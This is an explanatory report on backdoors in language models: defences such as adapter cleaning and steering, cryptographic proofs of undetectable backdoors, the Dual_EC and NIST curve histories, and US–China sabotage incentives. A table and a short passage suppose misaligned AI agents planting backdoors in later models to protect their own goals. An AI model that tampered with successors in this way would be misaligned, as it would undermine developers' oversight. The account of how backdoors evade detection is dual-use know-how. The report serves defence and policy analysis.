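*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"; Antipov, November 2026) describes three new ways of neutralising backdoors in language models. One steers the malicious behaviour into a separate block of the network during training. The developer then switches off that block by setting a single parameter to zero. In most tests, this cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%.

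Another method starts from a finished model with an unknown backdoor. The defender makes several copies, plants a different backdoor in each, and looks for components that all of these backdoors changed. The defender then suppresses those components and fine-tunes lightly, which is meant to disable the unknown backdoor as well.

The third method, by Li and Kim, cleans LoRA adapters, the small additions that people train and share to customise a model. It reduced attack success from nearly 100% to less than 10% without any retraining. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, describe the method and test how well it holds up. If $\Delta W$ is the change that the adapter makes to a weight matrix, the cleaned version is

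$$\Delta W' = (I-UU^{\top})\,\Delta W\,(I-VV^{\top})$$

The columns of $V$ and $U$ are, respectively, input and output directions that seem to carry the backdoor. Multiplying by $I-UU^{\top}$ removes the component along $U$ and keeps the rest, and the factor on the right does the same for $V$.

The defender has to estimate these directions without knowing the trigger. Fu and Gao did this with polite phrases such as "thank you". They ran 12 instructions with and without such phrases, recorded how the adapter's output changed, and removed the main direction of change. This took less than five seconds and cut attack success from 60.4% to 0%. It works because an adapter can use only a few directions (eight in these tests), and the strongest tends to dominate its response to any change in the input. If the backdoor also relies on that direction, the defender can find it using harmless phrases.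 The method failed on one model, Spark-X2.6-4B, where the backdoor was spread more evenly across directions.

Fu and Gao then fine-tuned the cleaned adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass over them, the backdoor's success rate was back up to between 91.7% and 97.2% in adapters cleaned with Li and Kim's method. Fine-pruning and several other treatments did no better, including the one in *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which realigns an adapter's directions in under 20 seconds. A model that had never had the backdoor was still at 0% after one pass. The treatments had evidently blocked the backdoor but left most of what the adapter had learned about it.

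After two passes, the clean model also reached 100%. An attacker who can feed a model five well-chosen examples twice can therefore plant the backdoor from scratch, and the remnants of a removed backdoor save only one pass. Those remnants matter more when a small amount of similar poison gets into later training by another route. Fu and Gao's own improved method, which removes more directions, kept the figure near 0% after one pass and at about 43% after two.

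All these adapter treatments assume that the underlying model is clean. If it is, a defender can always remove the backdoor by deleting the whole adapter, but this also removes any skill the adapter added.

### Steering a model away from its payload

A defender could also try to suppress a backdoor while the model runs. In activation steering, the user adds a fixed vector to the model's activations at every step:

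$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where $d$ is a direction linked to some behaviour and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. Anthropic's probes had already supplied a candidate for $d$, the yes-or-no direction that predicted when a sleeper agent would misbehave. Pushing the model the other way might therefore keep it well behaved.

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned with people who download abliterated models and can't tell whether the publisher changed anything else. They counted more than 9,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face. Steering along a direction built from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models.

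A direction can predict a behaviour without causing it. The payload may depend on other parts of the model, which keep working when the user steers along $d$. Harabor and colleagues got better results with a direction built from the trigger itself, but a user who knew the trigger could block it. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. This is a reason for some caution about TrojAI's fidelity scores for language models, which were based on such a benchmark.

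### A trigger that works like a signature

These experiments test particular treatments against particular backdoors, and a cleverer attacker might build one that defeats them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether an attacker could build a backdoor that no defender can find.

In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. On the side, the firm tells customers, for a fee, how to change a few unimportant details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves the loan.

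The firm can do this with a digital signature, the same tool that publishers use to sign files. It keeps a private key $k$ and builds the matching public key $K$ into the model. Each application $x$ consists of its main content $m$ and some unimportant digits $s$. The backdoored model $\tilde h$ treats these digits as a possible signature on the content:

$$\tilde h(x)=\begin{cases}\text{approve} & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature on } m \text{ under } K\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

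where $h$ is the honest model. For a paying customer, the firm computes $s$ with its private key and tells the customer which digits to write. Everyone else gets the honest model's answer, because the chance that an application's digits happen to form a valid signature is negligible. With a typical modern scheme it is no more than about 1 in $10^{38}$. (The input needs room for a few hundred spare bits, which is a lot for a loan form but very little for a photograph.)

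Suppose a tester had a fast method for finding an application on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ disagree. Every such application contains a valid signature, so the tester could use the method to forge signatures without the private key. If the signature scheme is secure, no such method exists, even if the tester can also query the honest model.

Trigger inversion fails here because every application needs its own signature, so there is no common pattern to recover. It also fails because a nearly correct signature is rejected just like a random one, so there is no way to tell whether the search is getting closer. Someone who has seen many signed applications still can't sign a new one, whereas anyone who sees a sticky note set off the backdoor in a road-sign classifier can copy the note.

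The proof assumes only that a secure signature scheme exists. The construction works on any classifier, because the firm adds the signature check after training. But the proof covers only testers who send queries and read the answers. A tester who can read the weights might find the check and, because a loan model has no legitimate need for a signature check, conclude that the model has a backdoor. The tester still would not know how to trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build this kind of backdoor so that further training by gradient descent, the usual way of fine-tuning, does not remove it.

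### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues have a stronger result for some simpler models. One type, called random Fourier features, turns an input $x$ into a long list of numbers,

$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)$$

in which the vectors $g_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ are random and stay fixed. Training only chooses weights $w_i$ for combining these numbers, and the sign of $\sum_i w_i\phi_i(x)$ decides the label.

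The attacker runs the training honestly, on the correct data, and cheats only in drawing the random vectors. In simplified form, the attacker picks a secret vector $v$ and chooses each $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot v$ is very close to half of an odd number, such as 0.5 or 1.5. Adding $v$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn:

$$\phi_i(x+v)\approx\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)+\pi\big)=-\phi_i(x)$$

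All the features change sign, so the label does too. A defender with all the weights and training data still has to tell the attacker's vectors from truly random ones. This is an instance of continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is infeasible because solving it would also solve hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A second construction, for networks with one hidden layer of random neurons, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a few measurements that vary together in a large, noisy table.

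Neither result extends to how developers train modern networks, because that training adjusts every layer and would change the vectors the attacker chose. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether networks trained by other popular methods can be backdoored in the same way. They also doubt that data poisoning can produce an undetectable backdoor, because spectral signatures would tend to expose it. That now looks too hopeful, given how much poison spectral signatures missed in later tests, but those misses don't prove that nobody can find the backdoors.

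The paper nonetheless concludes that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, which is true in the sense that no efficient detector can catch every backdoor. The backdoors people actually plant need not be hard to find, and Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors it was tested on.

A client can block the attack on random features by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the firm used them. This is realistic when the firm only rents out computing power, but much less so when the client is paying for the firm's expertise and can't specify the correct training procedure.

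The proofs also depend on assumptions that are well-tested conjectures, not theorems. The signature result is sturdier than the results about weights. An attacker can use any signature scheme that is still secure, so breaking one scheme wouldn't help defenders much, and a modest improvement in forging methods would only require longer keys. Each result about weights depends on the hardness of one particular problem, and a fast algorithm for that problem would also detect the backdoor. The assumptions were standard in 2022, but anyone relying on these results in late 2026 would have to check that they still hold against the latest algorithms for lattices and sparse PCA.

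### When a defender can win

A defender who has to judge a whole model in advance has the hardest version of the task. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier one, in which the defender sees a particular input and only has to decide whether it contains the trigger. They describe it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean model $f$ and a distribution of inputs.
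2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model $f^*$ that gives the wrong answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random draw is essential because an attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose a "clean" model that already behaved oddly on $x^*$, then make the "backdoored" one by removing the oddity. The two cases would look alike, so the defender could only guess. But the random draw also limits how far the theorems apply to real attacks, because real attackers choose their own triggers, often strings that never occur in ordinary data.

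If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of winning is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big)$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of inputs to which models of that type can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. The symbol $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor".

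The winning strategy is to relearn the clean model's output from the suspect model's behaviour. Suppose $d=100$ and the attacker has changed the model's output on one input in a million. The defender collects 10,000 random inputs with the suspect model's outputs and uses them to predict its output on the input in question. A good learning method will be wrong at most about 1% of the time, and the chance that the sample includes one of the inputs the attacker targeted is also about 1%. If the prediction differs from the suspect model's output, the input probably contains the trigger. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a vote lowers the error further.

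This helps little with a large neural network, because its VC dimension is at least roughly the number of its weights. Relearning a single answer could therefore take billions of examples, and the defender would in effect be training a replacement model.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with realistic limits on computing power can win efficiently for any type of model that is efficiently learnable from examples. They also prove that no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size, if certain cryptographic tools exist. The main tool is indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The attacker starts with a program whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored version flips the answer on $x^*$, and the scrambling hides where the flip happens.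 The original answer there already looked random, so the flipped one doesn't stand out. Ordinary training doesn't produce scrambled programs like these, so the proof rules out a universal defence but doesn't show that trained networks can't be defended.

Christiano and colleagues also found a case where defence is easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the questions. Suppose the clean and backdoored trees each have at most 1,000 end points, and they disagree on at most one input in a trillion (about $2^{-40}$). If the clean tree asks $a$ questions about the trigger and the backdoored tree asks $b$, every input that gives the same answers to all of them also gets conflicting labels. Those inputs make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of the total, so

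$$2^{-(a+b)}\le 2^{-40}, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad a+b\ge 40$$

A random input reaches an end point 20 or more questions deep with probability at most $1000/2^{20}$, about 0.1%. So $a$ is almost always below 20, and $b$ must then be above 20. The defender can reject any input that needs more than 20 questions and will be right about 99.9% of the time in either case.

This defence works by examining the model's mechanism, without needing the correct answer. A similar shortcut for neural networks would be very valuable, but it would need some measurable sign, like the number of questions, that a model is treating an input as a rare exception. Anthropic's probes may have detected such a sign in the sleeper agents, but nobody has proved that a careful attacker must leave one.

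### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove a backdoor, whether or not anyone could detect it, to washing hands without first checking them for germs. The paper credits this comparison to Or Zamir.

The simplest case is a model that should compute a linear rule, for which $f(x+r)=f(x)+f(r)$. Suppose it works on whole numbers that wrap around at some limit, like hours on a clock. It gives correct answers on 99% of inputs, but the attacker has corrupted the rest, including the input $x$ that the user cares about. Instead of asking about $x$, the user picks a random number $r$ and computes

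$$f(x+r)-f(r)$$

On its own, each of $x+r$ and $r$ is completely random, so each has a 1% chance of being a corrupted input. The result is therefore right at least 98% of the time, even though the model's direct answer on $x$ is always wrong. Taking a majority vote over 25 different values of $r$ reduces the chance of error to less than one in a trillion. This process doesn't tell the user where the backdoor is, or whether there was one.

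Randomised smoothing, a common defence against adversarial examples, looks similar but lacks this protection. It queries the model at random points close to $x$ and combines the answers, so an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's outputs throughout the neighbourhood of $x$. This barely changes overall accuracy, because the neighbourhood is a tiny part of all possible inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that smoothing can work, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger alters an input. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can design a trigger to withstand it.

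The 2024 paper extends the idea to linear and polynomial rules on ordinary real numbers, with some noise in the true labels. It also shows how to clean an entire model when the correct answers depend mainly on a few simple patterns in the input, as they do for a shallow decision tree. The influence of each pattern $S$ is an average over all inputs,

$$\hat f(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,\chi_S(x)\big]$$

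where both the model's answer $f(x)$ and the pattern $\chi_S(x)$ are either 1 or −1. If the attacker changes the answers on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, no average can move by more than $2\varepsilon$. The defender queries the suspect model to find the patterns with a large influence and builds a new model from those alone. A backdoor that affects one input in a million can't noticeably change which patterns these are.

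Goldwasser and colleagues assume nothing about how the suspect model was made, except that it meets a level of accuracy the defender can check. They do assume that the task has a simple mathematical form. Their method would remove even a backdoor protected by a perfect signature. They present the work as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day protect real systems.

The trick with $r$ works because a user can replace one question with two random ones whose answers together determine the answer to the first. Nobody knows how to do that with a request to a language model to summarise a contract or fix a program. Rewording the request is the nearest equivalent, but the reworded versions all mean the same thing, so a backdoor triggered by the subject of the request would affect all of them.

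## Why backdoors endanger both sides of a rivalry

Nobody can yet reliably find or remove backdoors in large language models. A government might conclude that it should plant some in its rival's models and guard its own as well as it can. The opposing view is that rival states, especially the United States and China, would both be safer if backdoors became much harder for anyone to plant.

The view that backdoors endanger both sides of a rivalry rests on five claims. First, both sides train on much of the same data and build on each other's models. Second, terrorists, insiders and AI agents can plant backdoors too. Third, someone other than a backdoor's maker may gain control of it. Fourth, a hidden fault in a weapon or a power grid can start a crisis that neither government wanted. Fifth, suspicion does harm even where there is no backdoor. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims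 than for others, and some strategists argue that states should keep the ability to sabotage each other's AI.

### Shared data and borrowed models

Developers in both countries collect training data from the same public websites, including Wikipedia and GitHub. A state that plants poisoned text there to reach its rival's models can't stop its own companies from collecting it unless it gives them a list of pages to leave out. Many engineers would then know about the operation, and if the list leaked, the rival would know exactly what to remove.

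Shared data makes it likely that both sides pick up the poison, but the attacker can still limit the harm at home by choosing a trigger that seldom occurs there. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a Chinese operation whose backdoor reacts to the way American programmers write comments, or to naming styles that only US federal contractors use. Chinese models trained on the same text might also carry this backdoor, but their users would rarely set it off.

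Models also move between the two countries. Americans download Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, and Chinese developers have built on Llama, from the American company Meta. Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also published a version of Llama that it had trained on the answers of its own model, R1.

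That version of Llama shows that a hidden flaw can spread through distillation. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned certain topics politically sensitive in China. The Llama version had much the same weakness, and it was often more extreme.

A backdoor with a rare trigger probably wouldn't spread this way. If the developer's questions never contain the trigger, the first model never shows the payload, so the second has no examples of it to copy. Subliminal learning could in principle still transfer the backdoor, but it generally requires both models to start from the same weights. Open weights spread backdoors more reliably, because anyone who downloads the model gets the backdoor with it.

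### Who else might plant a backdoor

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, with three other groups behind them:

| Attacker | Their assessment | Main route | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Most likely to attack | Intrusion, recruited staff, the supply chain | Diplomatic costs and retaliation if caught |
| Insiders | Moderately likely | Direct access to training data and systems | Prosecution |
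| Terrorist groups | Moderately likely to try, less likely to succeed | Crude poisoning of public data | Small budgets, limited skill, retaliation |
| Misaligned AI agents | Probably not yet capable, but perhaps soon | The work they do on training later models | Limits on where and how they run |

The threat of prosecution may deter some insiders less than others. US espionage law clearly covers an employee who works for a foreign government, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether the main computer-crime statute applies to someone who subverts a model through their authorized access. Executives face even weaker checks, since they can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. A company head who secretly made a frontier model loyal to themselves would endanger their own government first.

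Claude agents have already built working backdoors, so lack of skill is now less of an obstacle for AI agents. But the Claude agents were following researchers' instructions, which is different from tampering with a successor to protect a goal of their own.

Ordinary criminals may also have reason to plant backdoors, although Banerjee and Aarne leave them out on the grounds that ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. A backdoor that makes a coding agent run commands gives an attacker the same access that password thieves have sought by uploading fake models to Hugging Face.

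Some Chinese and American experts already agree that non-state attackers are a shared problem. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by members of both delegations to an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Kyle Chan, on the American side, writes that both countries have a national interest in preventing AI-enabled attacks on their infrastructure. Qi Haotian, on the Chinese side, says that preventing such harm isn't a concession to a rival, and notes that models, data sets and open-source tools cross borders. Both write about the misuse of working models and don't discuss backdoors, but their reasoning also applies to a terrorist group that poisons public text, because the group can't choose which country's developers will collect it.

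The ranking in the table complicates the case for cooperation. If states are the most likely attackers, each side's main worry is the other, and working together against terrorists would not remove that worry. But many defences work against all attackers. A filter that catches a terrorist's crudely poisoned data also forces a foreign intelligence service to work harder.

### Dual_EC and the Juniper break-in

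The maker of a backdoor may hope to be the only one who can use it. Security specialists call such a backdoor NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". The standard example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST published in 2006. The US National Security Agency (NSA) put a backdoor in it (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*).

Encryption needs random numbers that an eavesdropper can't predict. Dual_EC makes them from two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points one can add together. Adding $P$ to itself $k$ times gives $kP$. This is easy to compute, but working back from $kP$ to $k$ is, as far as the design assumes, infeasible. In each round, the generator turns its secret state $s$ into a new state $s'$ and an output $r$:

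$$s' = x(sP), \qquad r = x(s'Q)$$

where $x$ takes the first coordinate of a point. Suppose that whoever chose the points made sure that $P=dQ$ and kept the number $d$. From the output $r$, that person can reconstruct the point $s'Q$ and multiply it by $d$:

$$d\,(s'Q) = s'(dQ) = s'P$$

The first coordinate of $s'P$ is the generator's next state, so the holder of $d$ can predict every later output, even though the numbers look random to everyone else. The real generator withholds 16 bits of each output, which leaves about 65,000 possibilities to try.

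Juniper Networks, an American company, used Dual_EC in its NetScreen firewalls, with a $Q$ of its own in place of the one in the standard. In 2012 an intruder replaced that $Q$ with another. Juniper did not announce that it had found unauthorised code until December 2015. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway and colleagues, 2016) concluded that whoever chose the new $Q$ could have decrypted private traffic passing through the firewalls. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed a hacking group linked to the Chinese government.

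Nobody has shown that the NSA or anyone else held the $d$ matching Juniper's original $Q$, so the common description of this as one spy agency taking over another's backdoor goes slightly beyond the evidence. But Dual_EC already had a place for a secret key, so the intruder could make their own key work by changing one constant, without stealing a key or writing a new decryption mechanism.

The signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues has a similar weak point, because the model has to store the public key somewhere. An intruder who found the key and could edit the weights could replace it with their own and lock out the backdoor's original owner.

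Anyone who learns the trigger can use most of the backdoors that researchers have planted in language models, and Microsoft's scanner found working triggers for most of its test models. Hu and colleagues' command backdoor has another weakness, because its payload fetches a script from the attacker's server. If the payload names a web domain and the attacker stops paying for it, whoever buys the domain next controls every agent that has the backdoor.

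It now looks riskier for a state to trust the cryptographic locks on its backdoors, even if it has good cryptographers. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They added that labs outside the United States are doing such research too. They didn't name the affected systems, but said that NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards are unaffected, so a careful attacker could build a lock from those instead.

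### Faults that go off at the wrong time

Banerjee and Aarne describe a drone that works normally until it detects a particular marking on the battlefield, then malfunctions or fails to engage the target. The attacker would want this to happen in a war. But a backdoor can also activate without its trigger, as happened with one of Microsoft's edited agents. A drone on a peacetime patrol might detect something that resembles the marking. Its owner would then have an unexplained failure close to the rival's forces, and the rival couldn't explain it without admitting to sabotage.

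Finding a backdoor during a crisis could be as dangerous as triggering one. A government that finds one in its weapons doesn't know how many others it has missed, and may feel pressure to act while it still trusts its other weapons.

Civilian systems could face a slower version of the same problem. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, set in 2028, engineers take nine months to discover that a popular coding agent has been inserting subtle security flaws. Every system updated during that time is suspect, and companies have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell which code is safe. Anyone who found the flaws could also exploit them, including criminals with no connection to the attacker.

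A third party might want the two governments to misread an incident. Chan describes a non-state group that attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from another. Backdoors would suit such an attack because a model's behaviour rarely shows who planted them.

No public record links a backdoored model to a military accident, so the best evidence comes from ordinary software. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence used a backdoor in a Ukrainian accounting program to spread destructive malware called NotPetya. The malware shut down much of the Danish shipping company Maersk and also reached the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The case supports the claim that sabotage gets out of its makers' control. It also shows that a state may accept that risk, since the people who wrote the malware knew it could spread by itself.

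### The elliptic-curve seeds

In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, and these curves became some of the most widely used in the world. Part of each curve's equation came from hashing a 20-byte number called a seed. The NSA supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts.

Hashing was meant to stop anyone from rigging the curve, because nobody can work backwards from a desired curve to a seed. But the agency could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. By 2017, the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to do this for a hypothetical class of weak curves. It required about $2^{70}$ seeds to choose from.

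The best available account of the curves' seeds was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had hashed a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise, then forgotten the wording. Solinas died in 2023. *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters* reports that Weis asked NIST for its records on the curves, and that NIST replied in 2019 that it had none.

In October 2026, a team at Anthropic used Claude to find the real origin of the seeds behind the NIST elliptic curves. Somebody at the NSA had started an ordinary random-number generator from a computer's clock and tried its outputs in order until one gave a valid curve. The seed of the most popular curve, P-256, comes from a clock reading on 16 August 1997. Valsorda (2026) reproduced the result with a short program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*.

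The procedure isn't fully explained, because about half of the valid seeds it produces never appeared in the standard and nobody knows why. Valsorda therefore allows for some cheating. Suppose that the NSA could pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 valid curves from it. The number of choices is

$$63{,}072{,}000 \times 16 \approx 1.0\times10^{9} \approx 2^{30}$$

which is about a trillion times fewer than Bernstein and Lange's method needs. With a billion tries, the agency could expect to hit a weakness only if it affected at least one curve in a billion.

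The damage from 26 years of suspicion is hard to measure. Valsorda believes the suspicion harmed confidence in sound systems, but adds that practitioners had no serious concerns even before the discovery. Anthropic likewise says that most researchers already trusted the curves. The suspicion was also somewhat useful because it encouraged people to examine the curves closely.

Cook points out that Dual_EC made the suspicion reasonable, because an agency known to have put a backdoor in one standard can't expect people to take its word that another is safe. Commercial rivalry can produce similar accusations without such a precedent. Koblitz and Menezes (2015) report in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that in the early 1990s, supporters of the patented RSA system claimed the NSA had put a back door in DSA, a competing signature standard.

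A note written in 1997 could have prevented the controversy. Even without one, the NSA's innocence was unusually easy to establish, because the full calculation fits in a short program that runs on an ordinary computer. A company that a foreign government accuses of backdooring a language model has no comparable way to clear itself. It would have to account for months of training on trillions of tokens, and the methods for proving what a model was trained on are still too weak or too expensive.

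A system can also be unsafe when nobody has planted a weakness in it. According to the joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI, the newly found weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and have always existed. Users of AI models face the same problem with natural trojans, which nobody planted either.

### Less secure code for Tibet

CrowdStrike's result shows how hard it is to tell an attack from an accident. The company's researchers gave 50 programming tasks to R1 and varied the standing instructions, which said who the code was for and sometimes where that customer was based or who ran it. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. R1 did every task five times under each of 121 combinations, producing 30,250 responses. A second language model scored the code for security, and its verdicts were 91% accurate on 85 responses that a person had also scored.

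Without a description of the customer, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. When the customer was described as an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% were. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, or about 43%, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%.

Each combination received 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 programs. A rough calculation that treats each response as independent suggests that, if the descriptions made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in one or two of the 120 other combinations. The Tibet figure alone is therefore weak evidence. The pattern is more convincing, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after working out a detailed plan in its written reasoning.

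In a follow-up test, the researchers asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site had a working administration panel that anyone could open. They repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A website R1 built for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to do so may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things. That association could then have affected the code it writes, much as training GPT-4o on insecure code affected its answers to unrelated questions. VentureBeat, reporting the same findings, described DeepSeek as "weaponizing" Chinese regulation into a weakness in the software supply chain.

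The numbers fit CrowdStrike's explanation better than a planted backdoor of the usual kind. Successful backdoors often work on more than 90% of inputs with the trigger, whereas nearly three-quarters of the programs for Tibet had no such flaw. Some of the flawed code was also conspicuously bad, and one example wasn't valid in its programming language. But a patient attacker might keep the rate of flaws low to avoid detection. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the compromised agent stays within the normal range of errors for AI-written software, and a rise of eight percentage points would suit such an attacker.

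If other Chinese companies' models, trained independently under the same rules, showed the same pattern, the rules would be the likely cause. DeepSeek's training records would be better evidence. Without either, the US government has no sound basis for accusing China of an attack, although a Tibetan hospital has good reason to avoid the model.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

Both governments have acknowledged the danger in writing. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, directs NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to examine rivals' AI systems for security weaknesses, including possible backdoors. The centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September. Its most quoted result is that they were 12 times as susceptible as the US models tested to agent hijacking, in which an agent obeys malicious instructions it encounters.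 This is a serious weakness, but it can occur without a planted trigger and isn't evidence of one.

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 that lists backdoors in models and poisoned training data among the risks of AI. In August 2025, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, issued a public warning about data poisoning. The warning cited research in which false text making up 0.001% of the training data increased harmful output by 7.2%.

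In these documents, each government describes what it fears from others, but none promises restraint. Officials are also suspicious of hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip maker Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of any.

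The United States and China share many of the same broader concerns about AI. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 government and company documents in their original languages. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong agreement that users should be able to see how AI systems work. They left out international declarations, so the overlap is in what each country tells its own people, not just what it tells diplomats.

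That evidence is dated, however. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and President Trump has since rescinded an important one, President Biden's executive order on AI. Agreement on broad risks is also weak evidence of agreement on backdoors, because each government is a potential attacker as well as a potential victim.

### The case for keeping sabotage possible

Some strategists think that the ability to sabotage a rival's AI keeps the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no major power can let another build AI vastly better than humans at nearly everything. A state that kept control of such a system could dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of it would put everyone in danger. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and because states know this, none would try. The paper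 calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

Hendrycks and colleagues list possible actions in order of escalation, from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They see advantages in covert sabotage, which includes poisoning training data and using insiders to tamper with weights. Training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, which makes sabotage easier to hide, and an attack that leaves few signs causes little diplomatic trouble. A state that could no longer carry out covert sabotage might have only the more violent options left.

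This is a serious objection to the idea of a shared interest. A government that accepts the argument will want its rival's training pipeline to remain somewhat vulnerable, and won't want to share its best defences. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that such a standoff needs AI projects to be secure enough to keep their technology from terrorists but vulnerable enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. They doubt that this arrangement would be stable, and rate its risk of war as high.

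Backdoors are also poorly suited to deterrence. A threat deters a rival only if the rival knows about it, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. But a state that revealed a particular backdoor to make its threat credible would lose it, because the rival could stop using the model. The state could still advertise a general ability to plant backdoors, but the rival would then suspect sabotage in every unexplained failure of its systems.

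The kind of sabotage matters too. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly want to make dangerous training runs fail or produce disappointing models, while sparing everyday AI services. A backdoor, by contrast, leaves the model working well so that people will use it. A government could therefore want to keep the ability to ruin a rival's bid for superintelligence and still prefer a world without hidden triggers in hospitals, power grids and coding agents. In practice, the two kinds of sabotage are hard to separate, because the access controls and data checks that prevent one also hinder the other.

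### Unequal exposure and the temptation to cheat

The argument for a shared interest also assumes that both sides have a lot to lose, though one may have more to lose than the other. Americans can freely download Chinese open-weight models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. Chinese standards also expect a public chatbot built on another company's model to use a model registered with the authorities. Direct use of the rival's models therefore probably exposes the United States more than China.

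A country that relies heavily on AI also has more to lose. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. The potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. These figures cover only the United States, so they can't show whether it depends on AI more than its rivals do. But a government that believed its rival was more dependent on AI would see an advantage in keeping backdoors as a weapon.

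A simple example shows how unequal exposure affects the argument. Suppose that a state gains 4 points by planting backdoors in its rival's systems and loses 10 if the rival plants backdoors in its own. Its total is then:

| | Rival refrains | Rival plants backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| State refrains | 0 | −10 |
| State plants backdoors | 4 | −6 |

If the rival is in the same position, both would prefer mutual restraint, at 0 each, to mutual sabotage, at −6 each. But each state is 4 points better off planting backdoors, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and poor detection makes it worse because neither side could be confident of catching the other breaking a promise. If one state is less exposed and loses only 3 points to its rival's backdoors, mutual sabotage leaves it at +1, so it has no reason to want mutual restraint.

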